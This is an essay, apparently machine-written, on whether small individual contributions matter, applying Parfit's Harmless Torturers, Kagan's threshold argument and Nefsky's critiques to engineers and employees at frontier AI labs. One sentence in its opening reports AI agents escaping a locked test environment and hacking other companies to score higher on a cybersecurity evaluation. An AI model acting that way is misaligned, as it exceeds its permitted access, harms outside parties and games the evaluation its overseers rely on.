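# Do Small Individual Contributions Matter for AI Safety?

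## What would it mean for one person's contribution to matter?

Thousands of people build, test and sell the most capable AI models, and any of them may wonder whether what they do affects how the technology turns out. For example, a manager at a frontier lab (a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) might ask an engineer to make the next training run finish two weeks early. A computer science graduate might have to choose between a job in safety work, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and a better-paid job elsewhere. An employee at another lab might see colleagues release a model without a safety test that the company's own rules require, and have to decide whether to report it.

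The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which frontier labs make their models. Staff collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They train a model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refine the result, partly by rewarding the outputs they want. They then build the model into a product, release it and monitor how it performs. Making a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and competition can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. Many safety researchers worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. At worst, that could mean human extinction, though researchers disagree widely about how likely it is.

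Events in 2026 made the worry less hypothetical. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI for the UN (2026), said the same month that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

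### Three grounds for doubt

Suppose the engineer says, "It makes no difference what I do." People mean quite different things by this.

They may mean that the effect is too small for anyone to notice. If one household gives up its car, the atmosphere will contain slightly less carbon dioxide, but it is hard to believe that any particular person will suffer less as a result.

Or they may mean that the total is far from a threshold, the number of contributions at which the outcome changes. A candidate who is going to lose by forty thousand votes will still lose with one more. The extra vote counts as much as any other, but there are too few others for it to change the result.

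Or they may mean that someone else would do the same. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job researching chemical weapons. He thinks nobody should do such research, but he learns that if he declines, another scientist will accept. George's work might have a large effect on the world, but if the other scientist would do equivalent work, it makes no difference whether George takes the job. Companies reason the same way about each other. Axios describes the frontier labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down. All of them might be safer if all slowed, but a lab that slows alone may only lose its lead to a rival.

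More than one of these doubts can apply to a single act, and it helps to know which one explains why the act might not matter. The household that gives up its car may live under a cap-and-trade scheme, where firms buy permits to emit. Venkatesh points out that the household's saving then frees up permits, which other firms buy and use to emit the same amount. Total emissions stay the same, however large or small the saving is.

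The doubts also call for different replies. A voter usually can't know that the margin will be forty thousand, so there is some chance, however slim, that their vote will decide the election. Shelly Kagan's general argument for contributing relies on chances of this kind. The argument doesn't apply to George if another chemist is certain to take the job, because his refusal then has no chance of stopping the research, and its expected benefit is zero however high the stakes. Real employers cannot always find an equal replacement, though, and how often they do depends on the labour market.

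A person who can't eliminate a risk may still be able to reduce it. Some doubts about whether one person's contribution matters are bad reasoning because they overlook this. Climate change will still exist whatever one person does, and the same may well be true of the risk from AI, but both problems can be more or less severe.

### The Harmless Torturers

The standard example of a harm made up of imperceptible parts comes from philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers exactly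 as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

In both cases, the torturers turn switches a million times a day, a thousand times each. The only difference is how they distribute those turns among the victims. Parfit concludes that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. That seems right, though it is harder to explain why.

One explanation is that each torturer makes a thousand people's pain very slightly worse, and that this adds up to a great deal of suffering. Many people resist the idea that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Parfit argues against them using the relief of thirst, but the same argument applies to pain. Suppose that pain never worsens unless the victim can tell. Since the victim can't feel the difference a single press makes, they are no worse off after one press than before, no worse off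 after two than after one, and so on up to a thousand. If "no worse than" is transitive, a victim in agony is no worse off than at the start of the day, which is absurd. So either pain can worsen unnoticed, as Parfit believes, or comparisons of pain are not transitive, contrary to what everyone assumes.

Someone who takes the latter option needs another explanation of the wrong. Parfit suggests that each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group whose members together inflict great suffering. To show how the explanations differ, he imagines a morning when only one torturer turns up. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as five hundred turns of the switch would produce, and the lone torturer presses his button once. If the wrong lay in what the torturers did together, this man seems to do nothing wrong, because he is not acting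 as part of a group.

McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, traces a change in Parfit's view. In 1984 Parfit thought it better to appeal to what groups do, since fewer people would object. In the 1987 reprint he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts, and asked how it could matter morally whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature. McMahan agrees that collaboration is morally irrelevant, but he does not think the total suffering someone causes settles how bad their act is. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, with no overlap, so that a million people each feel a mild annoyance. Each person giving shocks causes as much pain in total as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are just as faint, yet what they do is plainly less bad. McMahan's explanation is that the torturer knowingly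 adds to something terrible that is happening to each victim.

If that is right, the engineer at the frontier lab cannot excuse their work by pointing out that most of the danger comes from other companies. Adding to a grave danger would be wrong whoever else was adding to it. The comparison has limits, though, because the torturers know that their buttons cause pain, while an engineer may honestly believe that speeding up a careful lab makes the world safer, since the likely alternative is a careless lab in the lead.

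The other disanalogy counts against the engineer. One person adds to the danger from AI mostly by slightly raising the probability of disaster, which can rise without anyone noticing. Parfit allows that someone might reasonably deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but he thinks it is implausible to deny that a very small chance is a chance. So "too small to notice" is a weaker excuse for the engineer than it was for the torturers.

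### Measuring what one person adds

The *individual difference* an act makes is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, including other people's reactions. Hardly anyone knows this in advance, so a person deciding whether to act must use the *expected difference*, which is the sum of the possible individual differences, each multiplied by its probability.

Here is how that might go for the employee who saw the skipped test, with invented figures. There is a 90% chance that managers ignore the report and nothing changes. There is an 8% chance that they run the test, find a fault and spare 1,000 people some harm. And there is a 2% chance that they push the employee out and hire someone less careful, who later misses a fault that harms 500 people. The expected difference is

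(0.90 × 0) + (0.08 × 1,000) − (0.02 × 500) = 70 people spared.

By far the most likely result is that the report achieves nothing, but the expected difference it makes is still 70 people. If a colleague would have reported the same thing anyway in three out of four of the cases where the report would have worked, the 8% shrinks to 2%. The risk of a careless successor stays the same, so the expected difference drops to 20 − 10 = 10. The report and the fault are the same as before, but the report now makes less difference because the fault would more often have been reported without it.

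People often give weight to outcomes that probably won't occur. Venkatesh gives the example of pointing a gun at someone and pulling the trigger when only one of several chambers is loaded. This is obviously wrong, even though most likely nothing will happen. Parfit argues similarly that nuclear engineers could perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but the same chance of killing a million people is equivalent, in expectation, to one certain death. And if every component of every reactor carries such a chance every day, ignoring chances of that size will lead to a catastrophe fairly soon.

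Dividing what a group achieves by the number of people in it can give the wrong answer about what one person should do. Parfit calls this the share-of-the-total view and illustrates the problem with a flooded mine. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and bring all the miners out. Four people are ready to do it. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handed. If all five go to the mine, each one's share is twenty lives, so on this view the fifth person should go to the mine. The ten other people would then die, even though the miners would have been saved without the fifth person.

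In another version there are only four possible rescuers, and if any of them stays away, all hundred miners die. One of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. Each rescuer's share is now only twenty-five lives, so on this view that person should leave. This is the opposite mistake, since a hundred people die so that fifty can live. The rescuer needs to know how many people survive if the rescuer goes to the mine and how many survive otherwise.

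The differences individuals make, unlike their shares of the credit, need not add up to the total. If the lift takes four people to work and only four are available, each of them saves a hundred more lives by helping than by staying at home. Those differences add up to four hundred, though there were only a hundred miners. This is not double counting, because each figure measures what depends on one person, given what the others do, rather than that person's share of the credit.

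The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July 2026 statement in which lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. If the statement led to a law, most signers could probably have stayed out without changing anything, while one who talked two hundred colleagues into joining might have been indispensable, so it would be wrong to credit each with a twelve-hundredth of the law. Similarly, the graduate choosing between jobs can estimate the value of the safety post by comparing what the team would achieve with them and with whoever it hired instead, not by dividing up the team's results. They can then weigh that difference against the good they could do in the other job.

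### Changing the outcome and having a reason to act

In another version of Parfit's mine example, four people are enough to raise the lift, but five stand on the platform. If any one of them had stayed at home, the miners would still have lived. So none of the five individually made a difference, even though together they saved a hundred people.

Whether an act changes the outcome doesn't settle whether there is reason to do it. An act may improve the outcome but ask too much of the person doing it. More surprisingly, an act may be wrong even if it changes nothing. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes any difference to whether the victim dies, yet nobody would conclude that both are innocent. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts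 that together do harm.

Making a difference may still matter. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, hold that a reason to contribute is only as strong as the expected benefit of contributing. They use a case from the philosopher Julia Nefsky. Two starving hikers have no money, and the only food for miles is in a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Three passers-by have a $5 bill, a $10 bill and a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The quarter's owner seems to have little reason to put it in, even if doing so would be fair or would show solidarity with the hikers.

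Neither X's shot nor the quarter changes the outcome, yet the shot is wrong and the quarter hardly matters. One difference is that X's bullet would have killed if Y had missed, whereas the quarter buys no extra food no matter what the other two passers-by put in. An engineer who takes on dangerous work that a colleague would otherwise have done is more like X in that respect. Philosophers disagree about whether this similarity gives the engineer a reason to refuse.

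## Can a small chance of tipping the outcome justify acting?

People who say their act makes no difference can seldom be certain of it. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that, in general, the small chance of making a large difference is a reason to contribute. His main example is a shopper buying a chicken.

Buying one factory-farmed chicken can affect how many the farm raises. The butcher doesn't reorder after each sale, but he has to restock to avoid running out. If he orders a new crate of 25 each time he has sold 25, then 24 of every 25 purchases have no effect on the farm, and one leads it to raise and kill another 25 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens' worth of suffering. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher reordered after every sale. Kagan assumes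 that this outweighs the shopper's enjoyment of eating the chicken.

The size of the crate drops out of the sum. Let every k-th act trigger a change worth k times v, so that v is the average change per act. Someone who doesn't know their place in the count has a 1 in k chance of triggering the change, so

expected difference = (1/k) × kv = v.

If k is larger, a given act is less likely to matter but matters more if it does, and the two effects cancel. This helps because nobody knows k. Real butchers order from suppliers, who call the farm only after many such orders, and the farm may expand by a thousand birds at a time.

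Kagan then corrects his first version. Suppose 67 people buy chickens today. The fiftieth buyer triggered the order for a second crate, but if she hadn't bought one, the next buyer would have triggered it instead. The butcher would have ordered two crates either way, so none of the 67 made a difference. Had there been exactly 50 buyers, all 50 would have made a difference, because losing any one of them would have reduced the order to one crate. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the total is a multiple of 25, and a shopper who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25. Similarly, if a petition succeeds with no signatures to spare, every signer was necessary, including the first.

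Kagan admits that the argument depends on the buyer not knowing whether his purchase will make a difference. He imagines a call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption, who have reliable information that the butcher orders in multiples of 25 and that 66 other people will buy a chicken today. He would then know that his purchase will harm no chickens, and he accepts that its consequences would give him no reason to refrain, unless he influences other shoppers. He thinks people almost never get such calls, but his critics think people often have roughly this kind of information.

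### Triggers in imperceptible harms

The chicken example doesn't settle Parfit's Harmless Torturers, where no single press of the button seems to matter, however many came before it. Kagan argues that no such case is possible. Suppose there is one victim and a thousand switches. With every switch off, the victim says he is in no pain, and with every switch on, he says he is in agony. If no switch changed how he felt, he would give the same answer at every step, including the last. So at least one switch changes how he feels. The change might be so slight that he reports mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might miss it when he compares the states just before and after the switch, and notice it only when he compares each of them with no current at all.

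Julia Nefsky objects that what the victim says can change without a change in what he feels. Nye, in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, illustrates this with a victim who starts to feel worse somewhere between the fifteenth and twenty-fifth switch and happens to say so at the twenty-first. There may be no fact about which switch made his pain worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks the shortcomings Nefsky finds in Kagan's argument are serious, but does not think she has shown that his conclusion is false.

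There are at least two ways to repair the argument. One is Hedden's version of Parfit's transitivity argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, which uses the phrase "exactly as painful as". The last state isn't exactly as painful as the first, so some step makes a difference, whether or not the victim can tell which. Two states can feel the same without being equally painful, just as two rods can differ in length by less than any instrument can detect. Hedden concedes that some outcomes may be neither better nor worse than each other nor exactly equal, in which case a long series of steps could end badly without any step being definitely for the worse. He thinks a suitable rule for deciding between such outcomes solves this problem.

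Nye accepts that the boundaries are vague and reaches Kagan's conclusion anyway. Wherever we draw the lines, the steps from no pain to agony must add up to the whole difference between them. If a torturer is equally likely to be responsible for any of the thousand steps, he should expect to do each victim a thousandth of the full harm. Across a thousand victims, that adds up to one person's full agony. This total is the same wherever the lines fall, so the torturer can't excuse himself by pointing out that nobody knows where they are. This seems the better repair, since it doesn't require a hidden fact about each switch. But it requires the torturer to have no idea which step is his, so it is open to the same challenge as the chicken example.

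### One signature among a thousand

A case with numbers shows how much depends on what a person knows. A lab has 1,001 employees, and its managers will delay a risky release if at least 501 of them sign a letter. One employee is deciding whether to add her name. She is pivotal, meaning that the letter would fail without her and succeed with her, only if exactly 500 of the other 1,000 sign. If each of them signs with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of that is

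P(pivotal) = C(1000, 500) × p^500 × (1 − p)^500.

Here C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to pick 500 people out of 1,000, which is about 2.7 × 10^299. The other two factors give the probability that any particular 500 sign and the other 500 don't.

She may have no idea what p is. If she thinks every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, she should average the formula over all of them:

∫₀¹ C(1000, 500) × p^500 × (1 − p)^500 dp = 1/1001.

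For someone who knows this little, every total from 0 to 1,000 signatures is equally likely, and only one of them makes her pivotal, so her chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,001. Suppose also that the delay would spare 100,000 people some harm.

| What she believes about her colleagues | Chance that she is pivotal | Expected number of people spared |
|---|---|---|
| Each signs with probability 0.5 | about 2.5% | about 2,500 |
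| Each signs with probability 0.4 | about 3 in 100 billion | about 0.000003 |
| The signing rate could be anything from 0 to 1 | 1 in 1,001 | about 100 |

Every row has the same number of employees, threshold and stakes. Lowering the signing rate from 0.5 to 0.4 makes her more than 700 million times less likely to be pivotal. At 0.4, she should expect about 400 signatures, and the total will typically differ from that by only about 15, so a total of exactly 500 is almost impossible. The last row is the case of Kagan's shopper, where the chance is one divided by the number of possible totals. The chance is higher than that for someone who knows the count will be close, and practically zero if they know it won't be.

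But she may not be certain that the rate is 0.4. Suppose she is 99% confident of it and gives the remaining 1% to having no idea what the rate is, as in the last row. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 0.01 × 1/1,001, or 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of people spared rises to about one. This chance is nearly 300,000 times larger than the one in the second row, which was so small mostly because it was calculated as if she could not be wrong about her colleagues.

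The formula also assumes that the colleagues decide independently, but real colleagues read the same news and watch each other, and some will sign only after enough others have. In the extreme case, either all thousand sign or none do. Both results could then be equally likely, yet her signature would have no chance of deciding between them. Nye and colleagues illustrate this with a union organiser who must choose between two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers, and three workers will come forward if the state passes a childcare bill, which has a 50% chance. One more organiser would be unnecessary if the bill passed and would not be enough if it failed. The night shift needs four, and the organiser has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join. Each shift has a 50% chance of forming a union if the organiser joins it, but the organiser can affect the result only on the night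 shift.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, grants for the sake of argument that there are thresholds everywhere, but denies that people are as ignorant of them as Kagan's argument requires. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts a month in his basement and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the surplus cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the increase, which would make the expected effect of buying a shirt one extra shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures knows that the chance is far lower, so low that the expected effect is practically zero.

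Richard's surplus is a buffer that absorbs small changes, and Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain many of them. For instance, meat that a supermarket can't sell may go to a dog food plant. Even a small buffer matters if it is reliable. When current demand reliably stays some distance from the next threshold, one purchase is very unlikely to close the gap, just as one vote is very unlikely to decide an election when one candidate has a dependable lead. Budolfson adds that a purchase might do little even if no buffer absorbed it. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect the size of their herds.

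Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds but don't remove them. A shopper can't know that she is far from a threshold unless she knows where it is and roughly how many other people will act. Budolfson's T-shirt customer knows both because the example stipulates them. Hedden says that not even experts could locate the thresholds in the world chicken market. He also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. Lower profits this year may not shrink this year's herds, but they leave ranchers with less to invest and discourage newcomers.

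The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell adds, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that Budolfson's argument works only if people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict. Someone considering changing their habits for moral reasons has grounds to suspect that others are too, which would make past totals a poor guide to the next one.

Hedden seems to have the stronger argument about chickens. A lab is a harder case because of an exception he allows in a footnote. Someone who knows neither the threshold nor the total can still have reason to think they are far apart, if whoever runs the system keeps them apart. Hedden doubts that this happens in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls world output. But a company is much more like Richard's basement. Its managers can see staff turnover, hire ahead of need and make sure that several people understand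 each system, so that no single departure stops a project. An engineer can therefore suspect that the project would survive one resignation without knowing how many it could survive. An unexpected letter is different, because managers may not have prepared for it.

An act may still be worth doing even where buffers lower its expected effect. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if it adds only 0.01 of a chicken to production. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham argue more generally that for an act to be wrong on these grounds, the chance of triggering the harm multiplied by the size of the harm must exceed what the person gains by acting. They imagine a restaurant that tortures a puppy for every ten orders of a chocolate mousse. A customer has a 1 in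 10 chance of placing the order that triggers the torture, so buying the mousse is wrong on these grounds only if the puppy's suffering outweighs ten times the extra pleasure of mousse over an ordinary chocolate bar. They conclude, correctly, that appealing to thresholds can't show that everyone should cooperate in every collective problem. The engineer therefore has to do the calculation for each decision.

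### Tiny chances and tiny differences

Nefsky doubts that calculations of this kind can explain why people should contribute. According to Chappell, she argues that in the cases that matter, a person has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of changing the outcome, and that others have a chance so small that for practical purposes they won't. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* extends this doubt to activism. Large numbers of signatures or protesters may move a government, she says, but it is hard to believe that its decision would depend on any ordinary person's name. Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) argues, against this kind of doubt, that treating a tiny chance as no chance, which Chappell calls "rounding to zero", can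 hide a large expected value. It also argues that if a system responds to a large change, and enough small changes make a large one, the system must be sensitive to at least one of the small ones. The letter example supports Chappell up to a point, because it is about as hard to believe that one signature among a thousand will be decisive when the chance is 2.5% as when it is 3 in 100 billion.

Nefsky has another argument, which applies even if the expected benefits of contributing outweigh the costs. Ms Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies off for weekends and drives her SUV for fun on Sundays. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives an old car to go hiking. Suppose that one of Green's drives emits as much as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure. Anyone who condemns Lavish's drive because of its expected harm must then condemn Green's too, which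 seems too harsh. Nye and colleagues answer that the strength of someone's reason to act doesn't settle whether they deserve blame for not acting on it. Green may have as much reason as Lavish to skip the drive without deserving the same blame. If so, the example is a problem for a theory of obligation, but not for the claim that small chances give people reasons to act.

Nefsky considers tiny expected differences by changing the Harmless Torturers case so that all thousand torturers work on one victim. Each can expect to add about a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain, and each gets a nice back massage for taking part. By expected value, each torturer seems to act acceptably, even though together they torture someone.

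Chappell replies that the details matter, since even a slight increase in pain is serious if it lasts for decades. But if each massage is worth more than the pain that comes with it, then a thousand massages are worth more than the victim's agony. Anyone who still objects must think that small pleasures for many people can't make up for terrible suffering in one, or that the sufferer's interests deserve extra weight. Chappell is right that this has nothing to do with whether one person makes a difference, because a single torturer who caused all the pain and gave all the massages would raise the same question. Someone who rejects the trade needs a principle beyond expected value, and so does someone who thinks that thousands of well-paid, interesting jobs can't make up for a small risk of catastrophe. Nefsky thinks a person can help bring about a result without making a difference to it.

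### Very small chances of very large stakes

Voting is the usual example of a tiny chance that is worth taking. Nye cites an estimate that the average American voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about 326 million citizens, so if one candidate would harm every one of them, the expected harm of voting for that candidate is 5.4 times the harm to one citizen. Nye then imagines a candidate who would cut US emissions to zero. Using John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions cause one or two deaths, Nye values an average vote for this candidate at five to ten lives. A vote in Wyoming, with a chance of only 1 in 30 billion, would still be worth about 317 days of someone's life. If the candidate would cut emissions by just 1%, that vote would be worth three days, which still justifies a trip to the polling station.

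When the stakes are high enough, though, this method makes almost any act with a conceivable connection to the outcome look important. Suppose that delaying the release would certainly save all eight billion people alive from extinction. Then even at a signing rate of 0.4, the employee's signature would save about a quarter of a life in expectation. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use his magic powers to repay you tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to be telling the truth, he can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than refusing.

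One response is to ignore chances below some cut-off, but this goes wrong when many people do it at once, as in Parfit's example of the nuclear engineers and in the case of the letter. If all 1,001 employees are ignorant of the signing rate, each has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being pivotal. If each ignores any chance below 1 in 500, nobody signs, even though the letter would have succeeded if they all had.

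A better response is to ask where the probability comes from. Nye's voting figure rests on an established way of counting votes and a long record of election results. Nothing comparable supports any figure for the mugger. The employee's 3 in 100 billion comes from an exact formula, but it is so sensitive to the signing rate that it isn't much more reliable. If the rate is 0.39 instead of 0.40, the chance is about 80 times smaller, and nobody can predict the rate to within one percentage point. She can reasonably say that she is unlikely to be pivotal and that her chance may be anything from negligible to perhaps one in a few thousand. That is too uncertain to justify multiplying 3 in 100 billion by eight billion lives and treating the answer as a measurement.

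She should also ask whether she is pushing in the right direction. Hedden notes that a voter must discount the value of a vote by the chance of having misjudged which candidate is better. If the delay would do good worth V with probability q, and otherwise do equal harm, perhaps by handing the lead to a careless rival, then the expected value of a signature that has a chance P of deciding the matter is

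P × V × (2q − 1).

At q = 0.9, this keeps 80% of its value, at q = 0.6 it keeps 20%, and at q = 0.5 it keeps none, however large V is. Nefsky reasons similarly about the weather. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a car journey might set off a distant storm, but she sees no reason to think it more likely to cause a storm than to prevent one, so the two chances cancel out. Many acts with a very small chance of affecting AI outcomes may also be as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, and then the size of the disaster is no reason to do them.

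Finally, whether a small chance justifies acting depends partly on whether the person has better chances elsewhere. Nye and colleagues describe a volunteer who can help either a candidate for governor who has a large lead and plenty of staff, or a candidate in a close local race who is short of help. The governor matters more, but the volunteer should choose the local race, where their work is more likely to decide the result. Likewise, the employee might do more by spending an afternoon finding a flaw in the release than by spending it on the letter. But signing takes a minute, so she may be able to do both.

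### Which decisions at a lab can one person tip?

A small board's vote has about as sharp a threshold as a decision can have. If five directors decide by majority, each is pivotal when the other four split evenly. The probability of this is 37.5% if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, about 35% if each supports the motion with probability 0.4, and 20% if every level of support from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The error about colleagues that made the letter hopeless hardly matters here, and a director can't plausibly claim to be too small a part of the company to make a difference.

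If a launch needs everyone's approval, the threshold for stopping it is a single refusal. When ten reviewers must all sign off, one reviewer's refusal changes the outcome only if the other nine approve. If each of those nine approves independently with probability 0.9, the chance that they all do is 0.9^9, or about 39%. But if executives can overrule the reviewers or appoint a more willing one, the real threshold is whatever it takes to make the executives stop, and one refusal may fall well short of that.

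The pace of research has no single threshold, and Budolfson's argument about emissions, as Nefsky reports it, applies well here. If one car journey pushes the world past some level of greenhouse gases, the rest of the traffic would have done so an instant later, so the driver has changed only the timing. Similarly, an engineer who speeds up a training run may bring forward a capability that the lab would have reached anyway. Whether that matters depends on what happens in the time gained or lost. An extra day matters a great deal if it lets testers finish before the launch, and very little if they have already finished. Nefsky allows one exception for emissions. If they peak and then decline, a journey just before the peak could push the world past a level it would otherwise never have reached. In the same way, if governments one day halt the development of more capable models, some of the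 work done before the halt will have determined how far the labs got, as well as how soon.

Safety culture looks even less like a vote, since no particular act turns a careless lab into a careful one, but that may be partly because "good safety culture" is a vague term. Chappell notes that it is vague whether a fish population has a "healthy ability to replenish" itself, though the underlying facts, such as how many fish are left, are precise. A lab's safety culture likewise rests on precise facts, such as whether someone ran a particular test or dropped a concern after a manager frowned. One person who insists on a test that colleagues were about to skip may catch the fault it was designed to find, even if an outsider could detect no change in the lab's culture.

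## Is there a reason to contribute if the outcome would be the same without you?

Some people know enough about their situation to rule out any real chance of changing the outcome. Suppose 500 engineers at a frontier lab are working on a training run, and one of them thinks it reckless. Any 400 of them could finish it on schedule, so it would take 101 refusals to stop it. Nobody else is about to refuse, and if this engineer did, managers would divide the work among the other 499. The argument from small chances then gives the engineer practically no reason to refuse.

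Several philosophers think there can be a reason to contribute even if the outcome would be the same without you. Their examples are about thirst, bombing raids and climate change, so applying their arguments to the engineer is an extrapolation.

### Acts that do harm together

Parfit blames both of his gunmen because their shots together do harm, even though neither shot makes a difference. In his view, a set of acts harms people if those people would have been better off had none of the acts happened. If the training run harms people, the work of the 500 engineers is such a set of acts, so each engineer may be acting wrongly.

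Deciding which acts belong to the set is difficult. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) retells a case of Parfit's in which Fred Astaire is dancing in the distance while the gunmen shoot. If neither the shots nor the dance had taken place, the victim would have lived, so Astaire seems to be one of the killers. Parfit avoids this by looking for the smallest set of acts without which the harm would not have happened, which leaves Astaire out.

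This rule works for two gunmen but not for 500 engineers. Any 101 of them could have stopped the run, so there are many smallest sets rather than one, and each engineer belongs to only about a fifth of them. A better rule might count everyone who belongs to at least one smallest set, which would include all 500 engineers and still exclude Astaire.

Nefsky argues in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a list of a group's members would not be enough, because someone who says "my act adds nothing" wants to know why belonging to the group should make the act wrong. She reports that Parfit proposed further principles to settle who belongs, and later admitted that they left out the acts he meant to include.

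Nefsky illustrates the problem with a man called Small, who is as weak as a two-year-old. He and some other people have to push a car up a hill. Even if he pushes as hard as he can, the car goes no faster and the others have no less to do. The philosopher Garrett Cullity holds that when a group ought to do something, it is unfair for some members to leave the work to the rest. But pushing can hardly be Small's fair share of the work if it doesn't help move the car. Nefsky thinks that appeals to groups and to fairness both fail unless we can first show that the individual's act does something useful.

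Fairness also gives no one a reason to go first. Cullity accepts that people who hold back before others have begun aren't taking advantage of anyone. But if eighty engineers had already refused and put their careers at risk, a colleague who agreed with them but kept working would be leaving them to carry the burden.

The engineer's refusal may be as useless as Small's pushing, but the engineer's work does contribute something, even though the run would finish without it. Nefsky contrasts Small with an ordinary case in which eight people push a car that six could manage. If one of the eight stops, the others have to push a bit harder. The engineer's work likewise moves the run forward, and somebody else has to do it if the engineer doesn't.

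### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Her main example is Parfit's Drops of Water. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, in agony from thirst. Ten thousand people outside the desert each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men and divide it equally. If most of these people pour in their pints, the men's suffering will end. But one pint gives each man only an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which makes no difference to how thirsty he feels.

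Nefsky holds that an act can be progress towards a change even if it doesn't determine whether the change happens. She says ordinary voters sometimes think this way, feeling that they have moved their candidate closer to winning without believing their vote will decide the election.

Some contributions are superfluous, though, and these don't help. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out her test. Take an act that could be part of what causes some outcome. It is non-superfluous if and only if, at the time the person acts,

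1. the outcome may come about,
2. the outcome may fail to come about, and
3. it may fail at least partly because too few people act in that way.

An act is superfluous if the outcome is already certain or already impossible, or if a shortage of such acts could not be part of the reason for failure. For example, a driver knows that parking is free after six and finds the meter already paid until then, but puts in more money anyway. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money was part of the reason there was no ticket, but it was superfluous because the driver could not have been ticketed for lack of money in the meter. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) describes passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets, although infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. The bailing may be what keeps the ship afloat, but it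 is superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway.

Refusing to work on the training run passes the test if 101 engineers might still refuse, but the run might also continue because too few do. If an automated system would finish the run no matter how many engineers refused, then refusing fails the test.

A reason can pass the test and still be weak. As Asker explains, Nefsky thinks a reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the act could contribute more, and when it is less settled whether the outcome will come about. Since nobody else is about to refuse, the engineer's reason is weak. Asker argues that this brings back the problem of tiny expected differences, because the helper is relying on a small chance of making a small contribution. A defender of Nefsky could answer that making progress is a strong reason in itself, however unlikely it is to bring about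 the outcome, but someone could equally say the same of having a small chance of making a difference. Asker finds neither claim convincing, and that seems right. Nefsky's account may explain why refusing isn't pointless, but the engineer's reason isn't strong unless there is some prospect of others refusing too.

Fanciullo doubts that help of this kind gives people a reason to contribute. He replaces the other 9,999 people in Drops of Water with one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint then looks useless, because the men will have plenty if the machine releases its water and will get a drop each if it doesn't. Yet the men may still go thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky's test seems to imply that the pint could help.

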